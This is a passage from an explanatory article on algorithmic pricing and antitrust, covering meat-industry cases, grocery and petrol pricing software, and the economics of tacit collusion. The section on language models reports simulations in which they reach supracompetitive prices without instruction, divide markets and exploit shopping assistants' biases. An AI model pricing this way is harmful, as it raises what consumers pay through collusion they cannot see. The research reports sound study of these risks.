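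The turkey case also produced the most detailed public account of an expert trying to separate coordination from other causes. Dr Williams, the buyers' expert, estimated how much turkey the industry would have produced from 2010 to 2016 without the alleged conspiracy. The regression controlled for the cost of dressed meat, consumer prices, population and disposable income, and adjusted separately for the 2015 bird flu outbreak, a 2011 food-poisoning scare and the recession. By this estimate, every processor produced less than it otherwise would have.

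The regression attributes to the alleged conspiracy any shortfall its controls don't explain, so anything else that was different about 2010 to 2016 could also account for it. It measures output rather than prices, and its estimate includes the effect of everything the producers allegedly did together, including emailing each other directly about production cuts. Harjani called the economic evidence "not particularly strong", but together with those emails it was enough to send three producers, Butterball, Jennie-O and Prestage, to trial for allegedly agreeing to restrict supply.

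The direct buyers' claims never reached a jury because Harjani cancelled the October 2026 trial when he gave preliminary approval to their last settlements (Law360's *Ill. Judge OKs Direct Buyers' Last Turkey Deals, Striking Trial*). In November, a judge gave final approval to about $90 million in settlements (PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026)). Some companies that sued separately can still take claims against Tyson to trial, according to Law360's *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit*.

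In the pork case, an expert for the buyers estimated that consumers lost at least $1.4 billion. That is roughly $11 per American household over the whole period of the case, though such claims usually cover only some states. The estimate covers damage from the alleged price-fixing conspiracy as a whole, not from the reports alone.

### The Agri Stats settlement

In February 2026, Judge Tunheim refused to end the Justice Department's case against Agri Stats early because "numerous fact issues remain" (MLex (2026)). Agri Stats settled on May 7, eleven days before the trial was due to start.

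The settlement bans the sales reports and any advice based on prices. Agri Stats may still report costs and output, but the data must be at least 45 days old on average and, with few exceptions, may appear only as averages for the whole industry or for each quarter of it. It must sell the remaining reports to anyone who wants them, including supermarkets. A monitor will check compliance for up to seven years. Agri Stats' subsidiary Express Markets may continue to publish price averages, which it already sells to buyers as well as processors. The public could comment on the settlement until early August 2026. Since May, a court order has required Agri Stats to follow the settlement's terms until the judge rules on it.

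These terms go further than RealPage's in one respect, because they give buyers the same information as sellers. A supermarket that can see the industry's average costs is better able to question a price increase. The American Economic Liberties Project objects that Agri Stats' consultants can still meet with competing processors, and that nobody can enforce the promise not to give advice on prices. If prices fall after the change, the drop should be easiest to see in chicken, because Agri Stats was still issuing chicken reports when the settlement took effect.

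### French fries and eggs

In November 2024, Redner's Markets, a Pennsylvania grocery chain, sued the four companies that make nearly all frozen potato products sold in the United States: Lamb Weston, McCain, J.R. Simplot and Cavendish Farms. Other buyers filed similar suits. The plaintiffs allege that the four companies raised prices almost in step and exchanged confidential information through data services, including PotatoTrac. Like Agri Stats, such a service would give producers information but not calculate their prices.

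An industry average reveals much more about each seller when there are four than when there are twenty. But four sellers can also follow each other's prices without a data service, because customers tell them about competitors' offers to get a better one. Similar price increases are therefore weak evidence of PotatoTrac's effect. Costs also rose for all four companies because extreme heat damaged the 2021 potato harvest in the Pacific Northwest, where much of the crop for fries grows.

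No court appears to have decided whether the potato companies coordinated, and no one appears to have published a careful estimate of how the data service affected prices. Such an estimate would need each company's contract prices for potatoes and a date when the service started, stopped or gained a member.

Producers can also manipulate a published price. In June 2026 the Justice Department (2026) and 17 states sued three egg producers, Cal-Maine, Hickman's and Versova, alleging that they coordinated to manipulate an egg price benchmark. When contracts tie egg prices to a benchmark, pushing it up also raises the price of eggs sold by other producers. This problem differs from data sharing and could occur even if every buyer could see the benchmark.

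### Pricing software that grocery chains share

Competing grocery chains buy pricing software from the same companies. DemandTec, which IBM bought in 2012, used to list Safeway, Target, Walmart and the Texas chain H-E-B as customers, though they may not all have used it to set prices. More recently, the retailers that tested prices on Instacart used software from its subsidiary Eversight.

Chains that share a vendor don't necessarily pool private data. Rivals' shelf prices are public, so a program can match or undercut them without confidential records. The private information would be how much each chain sells and what it pays suppliers. Chains already give their sales records to market researchers such as Circana and NielsenIQ, which combine them and sell the results to retailers and manufacturers. Those results describe what shoppers bought and don't recommend a price. They are also less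 one-sided than Agri Stats' reports were, because manufacturers can buy them too.

Nobody appears to have shown that a grocery pricing vendor uses one chain's private data to set another's prices, or to have measured whether chains that share a vendor charge more. The lack of evidence isn't reassuring in itself, since vendors rarely publish the complete customer lists that researchers would need to compare towns where rival supermarkets share a vendor with towns where they don't.

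A shared vendor could still make the mistake from the two-building example. When wholesale prices go up, all the supermarkets in a town may raise their prices in the same week, so the vendor could underestimate how many customers a store would lose by raising its prices alone. Random price tests at one chain avoid this error, so the tests that angered Instacart's customers would, in this respect, make accidental coordination less likely.

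## Whether separate pricing programs push prices up on their own

Software could weaken competition even if every seller ran its own program, with no common vendor, pooled data or agreement. Economists have worked out two ways this can happen. Programs that set prices by trial and error may learn to avoid price cuts, which are unprofitable if rivals' programs cut prices in response. Or one seller may reprice so much faster than its rival that the rival would gain little from a cut.

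Suppose two online shops sell the same tin of infant formula, which costs each of them $10. Some shoppers prefer one shop and some the other, and each shop's daily sales are

96 − 10 × own price + 6 × rival's price

If each shop chooses its best price separately, each charges $14, sells 40 tins and makes a profit of $160 a day. If both charged $17, each would sell 28 tins and make $196, which would give them their highest combined profit. But a shop that drops to $14.90 while its rival stays at $17 sells 49 tins and makes about $240.

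Whether that cut pays depends on what the rival does next. If both shops then charge $14 for two days before returning to $17, the shop that cut first gains $44 on the day of its cut and loses $36 on each of the next two days. A seller that expects this response will leave its price at $17. Economists call the response a punishment. When the threat of punishment keeps prices high without any agreement between sellers, they call it tacit collusion.

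### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could discover such punishments without help. They used Q-learning, a simple and well-known learning method. Each program keeps a table with a row for every combination of prices the two sellers could have charged last time, and a column for every price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices, that makes 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each round the program updates one cell:

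new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit just earned + d × best estimate in the next row)

Here a is the weight on new experience, which they varied between 0.025 and 0.25, and d is the weight on future profit. The program at first chooses prices at random, then gradually switches to the price with the highest estimate in its row.

The last term accounts for the rival's reaction. A price cut raises the program's immediate profit, but if the rival then cuts too, the program moves to a row where every price earns less. After enough rounds, the estimate for cutting falls below the estimate for leaving the price alone.

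Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated markets for each of 10,000 combinations of settings. They measured profits on a scale from the competitive level (0 percent) to the monopoly level (100 percent), and the average was between 70 and 90 percent. In the formula example, 85 percent on this scale would mean that each shop earned about $191 a day.

High prices alone wouldn't prove collusion, since badly trained programs can also charge too much. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other then cut its price too, and in most cases prices returned to their starting level after five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the seller that cut first ended up worse off. The gain dropped to 16 percent when the programs put little weight on future profit. It was also small when they had no memory of past prices, as expected if high prices depend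 on punishing price cuts.

The main objection is that the programs learn very slowly. With settings in the middle of the range, they needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. That would take eight years if they changed prices every five minutes, and more than 2,300 years if they changed them once a day, as rent software does. Prices begin to rise much earlier than that, and a company could train its program in a simulated market first. But when Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new rivals, the gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent, because each pair had learned to coordinate in its own way. The gain recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, which could still mean two centuries if prices change daily.

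The programs also had unusually little information about the market. In Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?*, the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay cite work in which learning programs stopped colluding once they were given the information that a lower price wins more customers. Real markets are also less stable than the simulated ones. When a competitor entered and left at random, the gain in Calvano and colleagues' simulations fell below 60 percent. They describe the work as a proof of concept, and it is hard to conclude more than that from it about supermarkets.

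### A seller who always has the last word

Brown and MacKay's own explanation doesn't depend on programs that learn. Suppose the first shop in the example changes its price once a day, while the second checks that price every few minutes and follows a fixed rule of charging whatever price is most profitable for it in response. The second shop then adds 30 cents for every dollar the first one adds. The first shop loses 8.2 sales per extra dollar instead of ten, so its most profitable price rises from $14 to $14.44.

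The table shows what happens under several rules, if the slower shop knows the rule and chooses its best price.

| Faster shop's rule | Slower shop's price | Faster shop's price | Slower shop's daily profit | Faster shop's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal speed) | $14.00 | $14.00 | $160 | $160 |
| Answer with its most profitable price | $14.44 | $14.13 | $162 | $171 |
| Always $1 cheaper | $16.25 | $15.25 | $156 | $215 |
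| Always match | $17.00 | $17.00 | $196 | $196 |
| Always $3 cheaper | $14.75 | $11.75 | $90 | $117 |

Matching a rival's price produces the same price as a cartel here, though it looks like tough competition. Undercutting by $1 also raises both prices, because the slower shop can't win customers by cutting its price when the faster shop will always be $1 cheaper. The faster shop then earns more than its share of the cartel's profit. A $3 undercut hurts both shops, so a sensible seller wouldn't choose it.

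These rules work only if the faster shop sticks to them. If the slower shop charges $17, a faster shop that always matches could earn more that day by charging $14.90 instead, and a slower shop that expected this wouldn't charge $17. A program commits the faster shop to its rule, because managers set the rule and seldom revisit it. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) shows that one seller that reprices faster and commits to its rule can push up prices even if its rival cares only about today's profit and so can't take part in collusion. In some cases shoppers do worse than under a cartel.

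Even if the slower shop doesn't know the rule exists, it will underestimate how strongly its customers react to price, like the landlord whose rival's program tracked nearby rents. If the rival matches every change, the shop loses four sales per extra dollar instead of ten, so it will move its price towards $17. Random price tests wouldn't correct this mistake, because the rival's program would react to the test prices too.

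Fixed pricing rules can also go wrong. Brown and MacKay recall two booksellers on Amazon, one of which priced a book at 0.9983 times the other's price, while the other charged 1.270589 times the first one's. Each round of repricing raised both prices by about 27 percent, and the book ended up at nearly $24 million. Smaller increases, such as an extra 44 cents on a tin of formula, are harder to notice.

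To look for evidence among real sellers, Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected about 3.6 million hourly prices of non-prescription allergy drugs from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. They call the retailers A to E without revealing which is which.

| Retailer | How often it can change prices | Price of the same product, compared with A |
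|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | – |
| B | Within the hour | 7% higher |
| C | Daily | 10% higher |
| D | Weekly | 28% higher |
| E | Weekly | 33% higher |

When retailer D changed a price, A made 13 percent more changes to the same product over the next three days than it otherwise would have, and B made 34 percent more. This is good evidence that the fast retailers watch the slow ones' prices, although they took days rather than minutes to respond. The slower retailers charge more, as the theory predicts, but the gap of 28 to 33 percent is much larger than the gaps in the example. Some of the difference probably has other causes, such as customers' loyalty to a particular pharmacy.

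Brown and MacKay estimate that the differences in pricing technology raise average prices by 5 percent and reduce consumer surplus by 4 percent. Both figures are relative to a simulated market where all retailers set prices at the same time. Nobody has observed these retailers without their programs, so the accuracy of the estimates depends on the model.

### Petrol stations

The best field evidence on a household necessity comes from German petrol stations. Since 2013 the stations have had to report every price change to the authorities in real time, and drivers can see the prices in apps. Software companies began selling pricing programs widely in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to compare stations before and after they adopted such programs.

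Like Calder-Wang and Kim with rent software, the four researchers had no list of adopters. They looked for stations that suddenly began pricing differently, for example by changing prices more often or responding faster to rivals. Clark and Ershov, two of the four, list four such signs in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) and explain that a station counted as an adopter if at least two appeared within four weeks of each other. Most of these changes came in the summer of 2017, just when the software arrived.

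Stations may have adopted the software because their local market was changing anyway, so the researchers used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted it as an instrument. This share is useful because a brand's headquarters can subsidise or support the technology for reasons unrelated to conditions at one station. The results would be misleading if brands introduced the software together with a new pricing strategy. As a check, a 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues used local broadband quality as the instrument instead and found similar but somewhat larger effects.

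The details of the study changed between versions, while the main result hardly moved.

| | 2021 draft | Version accepted for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of adoption | Three | Four |
| Stations counted as adopters | About 30% | About 20% |
| Average rise in an adopter's margin | About 9% | About 15% |
| Rise where every station in a small market adopted | About 38% (two stations) | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

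Margins did not rise significantly at stations with no competitor in their ZIP code, or in two-station markets where only one station adopted the software. If the software only forecast demand better, a lone station should have benefited too, so this pattern points to weaker competition.

The 38 percent rise in the margin meant a much smaller percentage rise in the pump price. The margin rose by 3.2 cents a litre and the price by 4 cents, which adds €2 to the cost of a 50-litre tank. If petrol costs €1.40 a litre, that is an increase of about 3 percent.

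The timing fits programs that learn, because margins in the two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs. After that adoption, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow an increase. A seller that expects every cut to be matched has no reason to make one. Simple matching rules could produce the same behaviour, but they wouldn't need a year to do it.

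The study can't show whether the programs were separate, because the researchers don't know which program any station used, and two neighbouring stations may have bought theirs from the same vendor. The researchers also inferred adoption from pricing behaviour, so a brand that ordered its managers to reprice more often by hand could look like an adopter. The result for markets with a single adopter is hard to reconcile with Brown and MacKay's theory, in which one fast seller is enough to raise prices. Perhaps German stations without the software already changed their prices too often for a rival's speed to matter much.

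Elsewhere, simple rules are common. Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, finds that three of Sweden's four major petrol chains use rule-based programs from outside providers. Where a station has only one competitor within a ten-minute drive, these programs seem to respond to price cuts faster than people do.

After companies settled an antitrust case in Australia, one petrol chain lost its access to fast, detailed data on rivals' prices, while its rivals kept theirs. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that competition then weakened and margins rose. A chain without this data can't react quickly to its rivals' prices, so its own prices become more predictable, and the others can charge more without fearing a sudden cut. This supports Brown and MacKay's claim that unequal speed raises prices, and suggests that taking data from one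 landlord or grocer at a time could raise prices too.

### Language models and ready-made rules

Calvano and colleagues' programs had to learn everything from experience, whereas language models start with a general knowledge of business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let such models set prices in simulated markets and found that they reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went, and the models' written reasoning suggested that they avoided price cuts because these could start a price war.

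Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, compared language models with people in the same market. In December 2025 they recruited participants online and analysed 966 of them, matched in pairs. In each of 50 rounds, a pair competed to sell one item at a whole-number price from 2 to 10. The seller with the lower price got the sale, and a coin toss settled ties. Players used a dashboard like those of commercial repricers to choose a starting price and rules for what to do after winning or losing a sale, rather than setting each price directly. Each pair played five games, and players could change their rules between games.

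If both sellers charge 2, the competitive price, each earns an average of 1 per round, and if both charge 10, each earns 5. Suppose both programs start at 10 and match any lower price. A seller that cuts its price to 9 earns 9 instead of 5 in that round, but each seller then earns 4.5 per round for the rest of the game, so the cut loses money unless the game is nearly over.

The researchers varied what the dashboard offered. A warning about price wars, of the kind real vendors publish, raised prices significantly. Prices were highest when the dashboard also explained that both sellers would profit from matching each other's prices, starting at 10, and offered a button that filled in those rules. A menu of three ready-made strategies raised prices no more than the warning alone. Access to a chatbot that gave neutral advice did not significantly change prices (p = 0.327), and a chatbot told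 to encourage cooperation added nothing to the warning's effect. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.3, an old model by 2026 standards, and about a third of the players who had both the warning and the chatbot never wrote to it.

When language models played the game themselves, those that work through a problem in writing before they answer, called reasoning models, reached prices well above those of the human players. Many of them chose rules that match the rival's price. Other models more often chose to undercut the rival, and their prices were low.

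This weakens both of the main objections to the 2020 simulations. A language model can pick a matching rule before the first sale, so it doesn't need 850,000 rounds to learn one. The more sophisticated programs also charged the most, although critics had expected collusion to disappear once programs took into account that lower prices attract customers.

But cooperation is easy to find in this game, which has two identical sellers, one product, and a customer who always buys, even at the highest price. Grocery customers don't always buy, and the programs that grocers and landlords have described mostly make forecasts rather than choose strategies this way. The experiment is more relevant to small online sellers, who already use repricers and may ask a chatbot to set them up.

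Simulated markets have produced other kinds of coordination. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which language models that sold several products, and could remember earlier rounds, divided the products between them instead of competing on each one. It also cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of shopping assistants at the consumer's expense. If households let such assistants order their groceries, a seller could gain from those biases without raising its prices above a rival's.

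### From fuel to food and rent

Coordination without an agreement gets harder as sellers are added. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the profit gain fell from 85 percent with two sellers to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. The German results also come from markets with two or three stations. A small town with two supermarkets resembles these markets. Most renters have many more landlords to choose from, and even in the concentrated Seattle ZIP code, ten companies managed most of the large buildings.

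Sellers have less reason to cut prices when rivals react quickly, as in the example of the meat processors. In the formula example, a shop that cuts its price gains $44 if its rival takes a day to react, but less than $2 if the rival reacts within an hour. But a landlord who fills an empty apartment with a cheap one-year lease keeps that tenant for the year, however quickly the building next door lowers its rents. Fast repricing therefore discourages price cuts less in housing than at petrol stations, where drivers choose again at each fill-up.

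Groceries are closer to petrol, since shoppers come back every week. American supermarkets still tend to update their shelf labels about once a week, which gives rivals' programs little to react to. Online grocers can change prices much faster, and Brown and MacKay mention similar pricing patterns among them in an article for Brookings. If more shopping moves online, the mechanism will affect a larger share of the food bill.

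Sellers can punish a rival's price cut only if they can see it. German petrol prices are public within minutes, and a grocer's program can read rivals' online prices. Landlords advertise their rents, but the advertisements may not mention a free month or a low renewal offer. Personalised coupons are also hard for rivals to monitor. A supermarket can undercut a competitor without changing a shelf price by sending $5 coupons to the competitor's regular customers. Such personalised discounts worry critics of surveillance pricing, but they may also make tacit collusion harder to sustain.

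The only close test in housing, by Calder-Wang and Kim, found little evidence that landlords on rival programs coordinate with each other. Their data end in 2019, so newer software could behave differently. For groceries, nobody appears to have measured how prices change when rival supermarkets in a town each adopt their own program.

If separate programs do raise prices, antitrust law offers little help, because in most countries it targets agreements between companies. Clark and Ershov note that a company generally breaks no rule by deciding on its own to adopt pricing software. Authorities could test programs in simulated markets and look for ones that punish price cuts. Brown and MacKay suggest limiting how often sellers may change their prices, perhaps to once a week. They concede that sellers would then respond more slowly to changes in demand and might charge more on average to cover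 the risk. A food shop that could change a price only once a week also couldn't mark down chicken that had to be sold that night.
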